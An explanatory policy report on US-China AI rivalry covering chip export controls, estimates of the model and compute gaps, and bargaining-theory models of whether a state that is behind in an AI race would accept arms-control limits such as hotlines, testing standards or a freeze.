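# Bargaining leverage and arms control in AI competition between rival states

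## What are the United States and China bargaining over, and where does each stand?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments regard the technology as important to their economic and military strength. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that AI developers depend on. Since 2024 the two governments have also held occasional talks about the dangers of AI. Chinese officials object to the restrictions, American officials want China to cooperate on safety, and both monitor who is ahead. Analysts disagree about whether a state that has fallen behind in an AI race becomes more or less willing to accept limits on it, and about whether the United States could trade access to chips for an agreement.

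In talks in November 2026, before a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to discuss three things with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng: safety protocols for AI, standards for testing advanced models, and a direct line for AI emergencies. The Los Angeles Times reported this agenda in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, and US officials told the newspaper that the chip restrictions were not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, expected the Chinese side to raise them anyway. Earlier meetings between Bessent and He had produced an agreement in principle to coordinate, and little else.

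The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of doing this improperly. When American officials made a similar charge in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington called it baseless, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

### Four kinds of agreement

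In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control more broadly than most people do, as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence if it comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. Their definition includes treaties that scrap missiles, but also a telephone line between two capitals or a promise about where not to use a weapon. The AI agreements now under discussion fit this definition, but some would require the state ahead in the race to give up much more than others.

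If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyber operation, a government might have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Security experts from the United States and China have therefore proposed a hotline for incidents that involve autonomous AI. The country that leads in AI would give up almost nothing by agreeing to one, because a hotline would not slow anyone's research and each side would disclose only what it chose to.

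Rules on military use require larger concessions. The same experts have proposed human control over consequential cyberattacks and red lines around nuclear systems. A state that accepts such rules gives up some uses of its AI, which may be valuable if it has the better systems, but it can keep building more capable models as fast as it likes.

How much the leader gives up under shared testing standards depends on what happens after a model fails. If the two governments merely agree on how to measure a model's ability to help with, say, a cyberattack, the leader loses a little secrecy. If a failed test delays a release, the standards will also slow developers, starting with the first to reach a dangerous capability.

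Limits on training or compute would directly affect one state's lead over the other. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. An agreement might cap the compute in a single training run or a country's total stock of it. It might slow the improvement of capabilities, which advocates call pacing, or freeze both sides where they are. An equal ceiling constrains the state with more compute first, whereas a freeze keeps the follower in second place for as long as the agreement lasts.

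Limits of this sort are also the hardest to check. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the fullest explanation there. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are deeply entangled and often functionally identical, so an inspector who could confirm a limit would also learn much about the other country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would rather leading states and firms agree on watermarks, distinct hardware or similar features that make military systems recognisable. The Shenzhen agenda did not raise this difficulty, because it contained a channel and testing standards but no limit on training or compute.

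### What the chips do, and what the controls cover

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and training and using it consist mostly of multiplication and addition in enormous amounts. An AI chip performs thousands of these simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. Fast memory beside the AI chip keeps it supplied with data. Developers link many thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day.

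Most of the gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Developers also need compute to serve customers and run research experiments, so an advantage in chips can lead to better methods. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so its case warrants some suspicion. The paper cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, but they also have a reason to stress it because they would like to buy more chips.

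The figures below use two units of chip performance. An "H100-equivalent" expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the calculation as dividing the chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's. US regulators use "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000. Both units measure only arithmetic, so they overstate the performance of chips with slow memory or poor software.

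Chip controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, renting out remote access to them, or selling the equipment to make them. In late 2026, US controls cover all three.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sets the rules for chip sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, it has considered these sales case by case if the chip falls below 21,000 TPP (total processing performance) and below a set memory speed. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The seller must show that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. BIS presumes that it will refuse sales of anything more powerful, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell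 and Rubin generations.

Even the permitted trade has stopped for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, then announced on November 17 that it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. The Chinese government also restricts H200 imports because it wants companies to use domestic processors, so a looser American rule does not by itself put chips in Chinese data centres. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

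Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips, and they depend on allies. The key machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the best of them. ASML's top models print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let the company sell them to China since 2019. In 2023 it widened the ban to cover the best of the older deep-ultraviolet machines. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend it to most of the remaining deep-ultraviolet machines and give allies eight months to follow. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reported that, as of early December, Congress had not decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires licences for American equipment bound for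 foreign-owned chip factories in China. BIS's *News and Updates* stated that the bureau would license existing operations there but not expansion or upgrades.

Remote access means using chips in somebody else's data centre, usually by renting them. BIS used to advise that such a service fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS changed this with an interim rule published on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies with headquarters in China, or in about twenty other listed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold is low compared with the capacity of a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which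 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. A foreign data centre that starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs authorisation, and those already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Separately, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for the chips themselves, except companies headquartered in the United States.

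The restrictions on remote access to chips are the newest part of the controls and may have the weakest legal basis. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and it is unclear whether existing law allows every part of the rule.

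### Ahead and behind on four measures

China trails the United States by months in model quality and by large multiples in compute and chipmaking. It may not trail at all in using AI across the economy.

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models as a lag, the time between the release of an American model and that of a Chinese one that matches it. Since 2023 that lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index. Every model at the frontier of the index over that period was American. A lag in months is less exact than it looks. New models come out at irregular intervals and almost never score the same, as the analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Anyone measuring the lag must therefore compare the Chinese model with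 the next American one above or below it, or draw smooth lines through both sets of scores, and each choice gives a different answer.

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models varied during 2026. In the spring, Stanford University's annual AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% American lead in March, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In May the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind and judged that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared that finding with an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had held fairly steady. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight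 models (which anyone can download) were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported the narrowest gap yet, 3% on a test called LiveBench, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

Weeks later, American models had pulled ahead again. On the Artificial Analysis index at the end of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. No Chinese model made the top ten. Part of the drop came from a change to the index in late October, when Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific tasks, harder reasoning and more private questions. This version ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro twelfth in the world, down from fourth under the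 previous one. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on the renewed American lead, considers the new version fairer because completing long and difficult work matters more today than answering questions.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Score gaps and time lags measure different things, and on a test where the leaders already score above 80 out of 100, a real difference in ability may show up as only two or three points. The gap also varies by subject. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly level with the top American models in mathematics but well behind in cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning. It also found the model weaker in private testing than DeepSeek's own report had suggested. The most useful figures for late 2026 are probably in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives an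 Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and says the gap could widen to nine months as American companies make distillation harder. All such estimates rest on models that outsiders can test. In April Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so comparing public models may understate the American lead.

The gap in compute is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch's chip ownership records and measures compute by electrical power, puts China's share at 11%. An Epoch estimate from May 2025 gave China 15%, but it covered only large clusters of chips, so the lower recent figure is poor evidence that China's share has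 fallen.

Smuggling makes China's share of the world's compute uncertain. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total near 2 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million, which would give China about 12%, or 9% to 17% across Epoch's range for smuggling. These shares are rough because the dates of the two estimates may not match exactly. If Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they would add nearly a third to the Chinese total of 2 million.

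These counts leave out rented compute. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company, those chips are counted neither as chips in China nor as chips that Chinese companies own. It is hard to establish how much compute Chinese developers rent this way, but they seem to depend on it. Reuters reported that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had delayed releases as access to chips tightened. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

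The gap in chipmaking is even wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines, so it makes such chips with older tools. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's usable supply in 2026 will be 73 times Huawei's. Forecasts of how quickly Chinese production will grow vary. The United States is also vulnerable, because one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips in the world's AI data centres. A disruption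 in Taiwan would hurt both countries, but Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the semiconductor supply as the United States.

There is no agreed measure of AI adoption, and the available substitutes put different countries ahead. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, but revenue understates use in China because a price war has lowered prices and several popular chatbots are free. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, but that comparison leaves out much of the Chinese state's spending. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024. These figures indicate automation and research activity, but they do not show how many firms or offices use AI models.

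The Chinese government says it wants specialised AI used throughout industry and is not seeking an all-powerful "superintelligence". If it is sincere, a seven-month lag at the frontier should trouble Chinese leaders less than American officials suppose. But there is reason to doubt it, because Chinese laboratories keep building frontier models, and a country that is behind has a diplomatic reason to play down their importance. Still, Anthropic, which thinks model quality matters most, accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead if it adopted them faster.

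Whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is widening or narrowing matters as much as its size, and depends partly on how China has kept up. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, they will tend to stay a fixed distance behind and slow down when the Americans do. In *America First*, mtslive concludes that the United States might therefore be able to control the pace of AI on its own, without a treaty, but admits that the argument is speculative. 祁 gives Chinese engineers more credit for developing new algorithms and getting more out of fewer chips, which suggests they could keep advancing if the Americans stopped. But 祁 also expects competing to become harder for them as American companies restrict copying and use their own models to speed up research on the next ones. Anthropic believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed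 the remaining gaps in its controls. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said in August that he would not be surprised if Chinese models started to dominate the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to The Straits Times.

Nobody yet knows which of these forecasts is right, and governments will bargain based on the one they believe. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of its true state. Among Chinese leaders who agree that China is now seven months behind, one who expects the lag to grow to two years has a reason to want a freeze soon, while one who expects to catch up in 2027 has a reason to wait.

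## In theory, does being behind make a state more willing to sign?

A state that is behind in a race can expect less if talks fail, so it should accept a worse deal than a state level with its rival would. It may still refuse to sign if the agreement on offer gives it less than it expects to gain by continuing to race. Bargaining theory helps explain when this happens, and why a state that is behind might reject a deal that would leave both sides better off.

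### What each side would accept

The standard model comes from the political scientist Fearon (1995), whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why states fight even though both lose something by fighting. In Fearon's example, two rivals can divide $100 between them or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

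The same reasoning fits an AI race. The prize is the lasting economic and military advantage of having the most advanced AI, with its value set at 1. Without an agreement, the follower wins with probability q and the leader with probability 1 − q. Each side loses k by racing, which includes its spending and its expected losses from a disaster that would harm both. The follower therefore expects q − k from racing, and the leader expects 1 − q − k.

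A deal gives the follower a share s of the prize and the leader 1 − s. The follower signs if s is at least q − k. The leader signs if 1 − s is at least 1 − q − k, or equivalently if s is at most q + k. These limits are the two sides' reservation points, the worst deal each would accept.

Suppose the follower has a 30% chance of winning and racing costs each side a tenth of the prize, so q is 0.3 and k is 0.1. Both sides will accept any deal that gives the follower between 0.2 and 0.4 of the prize. A freeze gives the follower whatever share it holds today. If that share is 0.1, the follower refuses, because it expects 0.2 from racing.

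Now suppose the follower's engineers run out of ways to make do with fewer chips, and its chance of winning falls to 0.15. The range moves down to between 0.05 and 0.25. The freeze the follower turned down before is now better for it than racing, so both sides sign.

In both cases, the follower holds a tenth of the prize and might be seven months behind. Only its prospects differ. In general, both sides accept a freeze when the follower's present share is within k of its chance of winning. The length of the lag therefore matters less than whether the follower expects to end up with more than it has now. A follower that is slightly behind and catching up may refuse a freeze that one far behind and losing ground would welcome.

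| Follower's chance of winning (q) | Cost of racing to each side (k) | Shares that both accept | Freeze that leaves the follower 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 | Follower refuses |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.25 | Both sign |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.50 | Both sign, the follower only just |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Leader refuses |

A follower can also be too weak to get the leader to agree to a freeze. When the follower has only a 0.05 chance of winning and racing is cheap, the leader would rather race than let the follower permanently keep a tenth of the prize.

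Falling behind moves both ends of the range down by the same amount and leaves its width at twice k. If governments could divide the prize however they liked, a weak follower would be just as likely to reach a deal as a strong one, though on worse terms. Its position affects the chance of agreement because real proposals come in a few fixed forms, such as a freeze or an equal ceiling. Fearon points out that states can usually overcome this with side payments or by linking one issue to another. In the case where the follower refuses the freeze, a payment worth 0.1 to it would bring it to its reservation point, and the leader could pay up to 0.3. This assumes that the payment leaves q unchanged, which would not be true of a payment in AI chips.

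Nobody can measure q, k or s in a real race. China has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, but compute is only one input to the prize, so that figure does not show what share a freeze would give China. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker and leaves out companies, allies and elections. Its most doubtful assumptions are that both sides agree about the odds and that both will keep any deal they sign.

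### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Suppose the follower believes it has a 40% chance of winning, while the leader puts that chance at 15%, with k still at 0.1. The follower now demands at least 0.3, but the leader will concede at most 0.25, so they can't reach a deal. They could have reached one if they had agreed on either estimate. The range of possible deals disappears whenever the follower's estimate of its own chance exceeds the leader's estimate of it by more than their combined costs of racing. In Fearon's $100 example, if each rival is certain of winning, each values war at $80, so no split can satisfy both.

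Disagreement this large is quite possible in AI. If Washington believed Anthropic's forecast that the United States could secure a lead of one to two years, and Beijing believed Clément Delangue's that Chinese models might dominate the frontier by 2027, each would think the other's best offer far too low. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives a reason to expect such differences to last. States cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and current tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

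Pessimism on both sides has the opposite effect. If the follower thinks its chance is 15% and the leader fears it is 30%, both will accept anything from 0.05 to 0.4. The best time to negotiate might therefore be when each government thinks it is losing.

Beliefs about the cost of racing also matter, and the two sides may disagree about it. With q at 0.3, a follower that thinks AI disasters are unlikely might put its own cost at 0.02 and demand 0.28. If it came to believe that the cost was 0.2, it would accept the freeze at 0.1, even though its chance of winning had not changed. Persuading the follower that the danger is real can therefore lower its demand, just as damaging its prospects can.

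In Fearon's model, k measures a state's costs relative to the value of winning, so a state that sees little to gain has a high k even if it expects little damage. Chinese officials who say that their country is not seeking superintelligence can therefore weaken its bargaining position. If American officials believe the statement, they will expect China to accept less in return for staying out of that race. If they don't, it will have little effect on the bargaining.

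Fearon notes that rational states should know that there is only one true probability of victory, so if the two governments' estimates differ, they should have a reason to exchange information. But each side also has a reason to mislead the other. A follower gets better terms by exaggerating its progress and hiding its fears, and the leader by claiming that the follower has no chance. Proof would be more persuasive than talk, but a government that proves how good its AI is may also reveal how to match or attack it.

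More information does not always bring agreement closer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain and Germany in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. The more they learned about his aims, the more certain they became that they could not accept them. The war did not result from a slight misjudgment of the concessions needed to keep the peace. Powell concludes that theories that explain war by missing information leave out cases in which the sides would fight even if they understood each other perfectly.

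### Promises that a stronger state would break

Powell explains many of those cases by the commitment problem. A deal fails because both sides know that one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no court or world government can force a state to keep its word. The lack of enforcement matters little while the balance of power is steady, but a great deal if one side expects to become much stronger.

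The bargaining model can show the problem if the prize pays out in two periods. Suppose a race in the first period decides who gets the prize in both, at a one-time cost of 0.1 to each side. The follower would have a 15% chance of winning a race in the first period, but a 60% chance if the leader waited until the second. In the second period, the follower would refuse any share below 0.5, because it could expect that much from racing.

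The leader can foresee this. Even if the follower gave up its entire share in the first period, the leader would get 1 now and at most 0.5 later, for a total of 1.5. Racing at once gives it an 85% chance of the prize in both periods, worth 1.6 after costs, so it races. Both would do better if the follower took nothing now and promised to accept 0.3 later. The leader would get 1.7, and the follower would get 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it expects from an immediate race. But in the second period, the follower could get 0.5 by breaking its promise.

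Fearon stressed that an expected shift in power does not cause this failure by itself. The rising state does not want to fight while it is weak, so it has a strong incentive to offer concessions. In the example, if the follower's chance rose only to 30%, it would settle for 0.2 in the second period, and the leader could get as much as 1.8 without racing. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift is both large and rapid. He traces three apparently different causes of war to this mechanism: preventive war, first-strike advantages, and disputes over things that make their owner stronger in later disputes.

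The same logic can make a follower reject a generous offer. Suppose the follower has a 30% chance of winning a race today but will have none in the second period, because the leader will have pulled too far ahead. Racing now is worth 0.5 to the follower, which is twice 0.3, minus the 0.1 cost of racing. The leader offers it 0.3 in each period, which would be worth 0.6 if the leader kept its word. But a follower with no chance of winning cannot hold the leader to its promise in the second period, so it values the offer at only 0.3 and refuses.

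The leader could solve this by giving the follower 0.5 at the start. A follower that expects to weaken should therefore care more about what it receives on signing than about promises for later years. But according to Powell, the side that is temporarily strong must receive at least as much as it could secure by using its strength now, and a transfer at signing may be too small for that. If the winner of the race would enjoy the prize for ten periods, racing is worth 2.9 to the follower, which is almost three times the whole value of one period, so no transfer at signing can match it.

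A prize that only one state can hold raises a similar difficulty. If the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others, rival states may seem to have nothing to divide. Fearon suggests that states could in principle settle such disputes by lottery and avoid the losses of war. Powell sees the obstacle as, again, commitment, because a state that lost the lottery could still decide to fight or race.

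A freeze is unusual because it addresses the cause of the commitment problem. If both sides really stop, the balance of power does not shift, and neither gains a new reason to break the agreement. This only works if each side can tell that the other has stopped. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might eventually help states make binding commitments, but governments negotiating in 2026 cannot rely on that.

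### Acting before the lead becomes decisive

Besides signing or racing, a follower can try to stop the leader, for example by sabotaging its data centres or, in the extreme case, by going to war. Theorists usually describe preventive war as an attack by a declining power on a rising one. The follower in an AI race can be the declining power even if its models improve every year, because decline is measured relative to the leader.

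The option of sabotage can make a weak follower harder to satisfy. Suppose its chance of winning by ordinary means has fallen to 0.05, so that racing is no longer worthwhile. In the basic model it would accept almost any freeze. But suppose sabotage could restore an even chance while lowering each side's expected payoff by 0.3, including the risk of war. Sabotage is then worth 0.2 to the follower, so it will reject a freeze that leaves it 0.1. The leader would also expect only 0.2 after sabotage, so it would concede up to 0.8 to avoid it. As in the earlier examples, there is a deal both sides would prefer, but the follower doubts whether the leader would honour it after its advantage became overwhelming.

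How much the follower fears this depends on what it thinks advanced AI can do. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues discuss worry that a superintelligent system could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that protects a weaker state. Fearon argues that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. If they are right, losing the race is less dangerous for the follower, and it has less reason to act early.

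Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. That seems right, but it applies more to crises than to calm decisions to attack. An open attack on a nuclear-armed leader would probably bring the follower a far greater loss than the 0.3 in the example, so hidden sabotage is the more plausible choice. Powell adds that a state may choose to fight if the cost of deterring a rival indefinitely is higher than the expected cost of removing the threat. A follower that must spend heavily every year just to avoid falling further behind might reason this way, even if it did not expect a sudden breakthrough.

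### When a follower holds back and when it gambles

So far k has been fixed. In reality, the chance of a disaster depends on how carefully each side develops its AI, which depends partly on how close the race is. Formal models of this relationship mostly leave out treaties and describe how much risk the competitors take without one.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the earliest influential example. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e measures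 enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but the second team influences how safely it does so. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so the follower values the leader's success at half its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can catch up by lowering its own to 0.2, which gives it a 20% chance of building a successful AI. If the follower doesn't compete, the leader has a 40% chance of success, which is worth the same to the follower, so it has no reason to lower its safety. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would try to overtake it.

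Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 reduces the risk to 20%, whereas raising enmity to 1 at the original lead increases it to 80%. When everyone knows the scores, the follower never actually gambles, but the possibility that it might makes the leader less careful.

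A follower that catches up has a better chance of winning and so demands more. But a closer race is more dangerous, which raises k for both sides and widens the range of deals they would accept. Near-equals may therefore have the most to gain from an agreement, even though that is when the follower demands the most.

*Racing to the Precipice* has clear limits as a guide to how states behave. In its model, capabilities never change, so no team can catch up. The teams choose only once, everyone suffers equally in a disaster, and there is no way to agree on a safety level. The paper also treats speed and safety as direct opposites, although some safety research makes AI more useful and might help a developer compete.

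In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. They find that a state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. But if the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower is willing to cut corners on safety for a chance to win.

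A rough example shows why distance and hostility both matter. Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of 1, the rival's victory counts as a loss of 0.5, and a follower that holds back is certain to lose. Gambling brings a 20% risk of disaster. Otherwise, a nearby follower wins 40% of the time, so its expected loss from gambling is 0.44, slightly better than the 0.5 from holding back. A distant follower wins only 10% of the time, so its expected loss from gambling is 0.56 and it does better to hold back. If the two sides were less hostile, and the rival's victory counted as a loss of only 0.3, the nearby follower would also do better to hold back.

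Stafford and colleagues conclude that, in the hostile case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up, because it no longer has to gamble. By contrast, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. The disagreement matters for policy because a government that uses chip controls to keep a hostile rival slightly behind might hold it at the most dangerous distance. Pushing the rival much further back would reduce its temptation to gamble, but letting it draw level might also do so.

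Safety research alone may not calm the race. When competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer can tempt a state to deploy them, which may cancel the benefit or even increase the total risk.

Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that followers gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. They also tended to copy an opponent who had just chosen it. Their position in the race and their opponent's last choice explained more of their behaviour than their attitudes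 to risk did.

The finding about falling behind came from exploratory analysis, so it needs further testing. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries, and the players did not have a government's advisers or responsibilities. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a state that sees itself falling behind will accept second place.

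The follower's response may depend on what it knows about the gap. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is safer when teams know less. With two fully hostile teams and capability as important as safety, the risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) find a more mixed result for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Rivals compete less if public information reveals that they are far apart, but sharply reduce safety to win if it reveals that they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than each state knowing only its own capability, except in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

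Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss how a state that overestimates its rival can invest too much in capability and too little in safety. The two governments therefore have a reason to share some estimates even if they cannot yet agree on limits. Sharing them would also help with conflicting beliefs about q. The exception is a race in which a small lead would be decisive, which is the kind of race that people who expect superintelligence tend to predict.

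*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) includes an agreement in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside power to enforce the bargain. But when the rewards for being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. As in the bargaining model, an offer that suits the follower at one gap may not suit it, or the leader, at another.

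*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. Its main version assumes two identical players, so the results cannot show whether being behind makes a state more cautious.

### Whether both sides would keep to a pause

Two models from 2026 deal directly with whether a leader and a follower would stop racing. In the first, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is whether superintelligence is possible.

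If both states regard catastrophe as bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they are less concerned, each will pause only if it expects the other to do so. If they are less concerned still, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly tied. It can also happen that the leader pauses because it has a comfortable lead and fears a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that case, being behind makes a state less willing to stop than its rival.

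Roussel and colleagues think that a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Much of their evidence is open letters and opinion polls, including polls of Americans. This is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the danger, and their view would decide whether the follower joined the pause or exploited it. The model also gives each state only two choices, whereas in practice a government could slow down, pause in public while continuing in secret, or ask for something in return.

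Secret development is the main threat to any pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building controls into AI chips, proposes judging agreements by how much the first state to cheat would improve its chance of winning. In the bargaining model, a follower with a 15% chance of winning accepts a freeze worth 0.1 to it. If cheating first would raise that chance to 30%, breaking the agreement is worth 0.2, so the freeze collapses even though the follower was willing to sign it.

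In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how this temptation changes during a pause. The follower in Gan's main example starts six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, and Gan assumes compute doubles every six months. After one year of the pause, a cheating follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months.

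The visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. Here Gan departs from Powell, whose commitment problem arises when power itself shifts. Even if the gap stays the same, the ability to break out can grow unseen, and each side must watch the other more closely because it would have less warning. After about 19 months in Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the two sides are willing to pay. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

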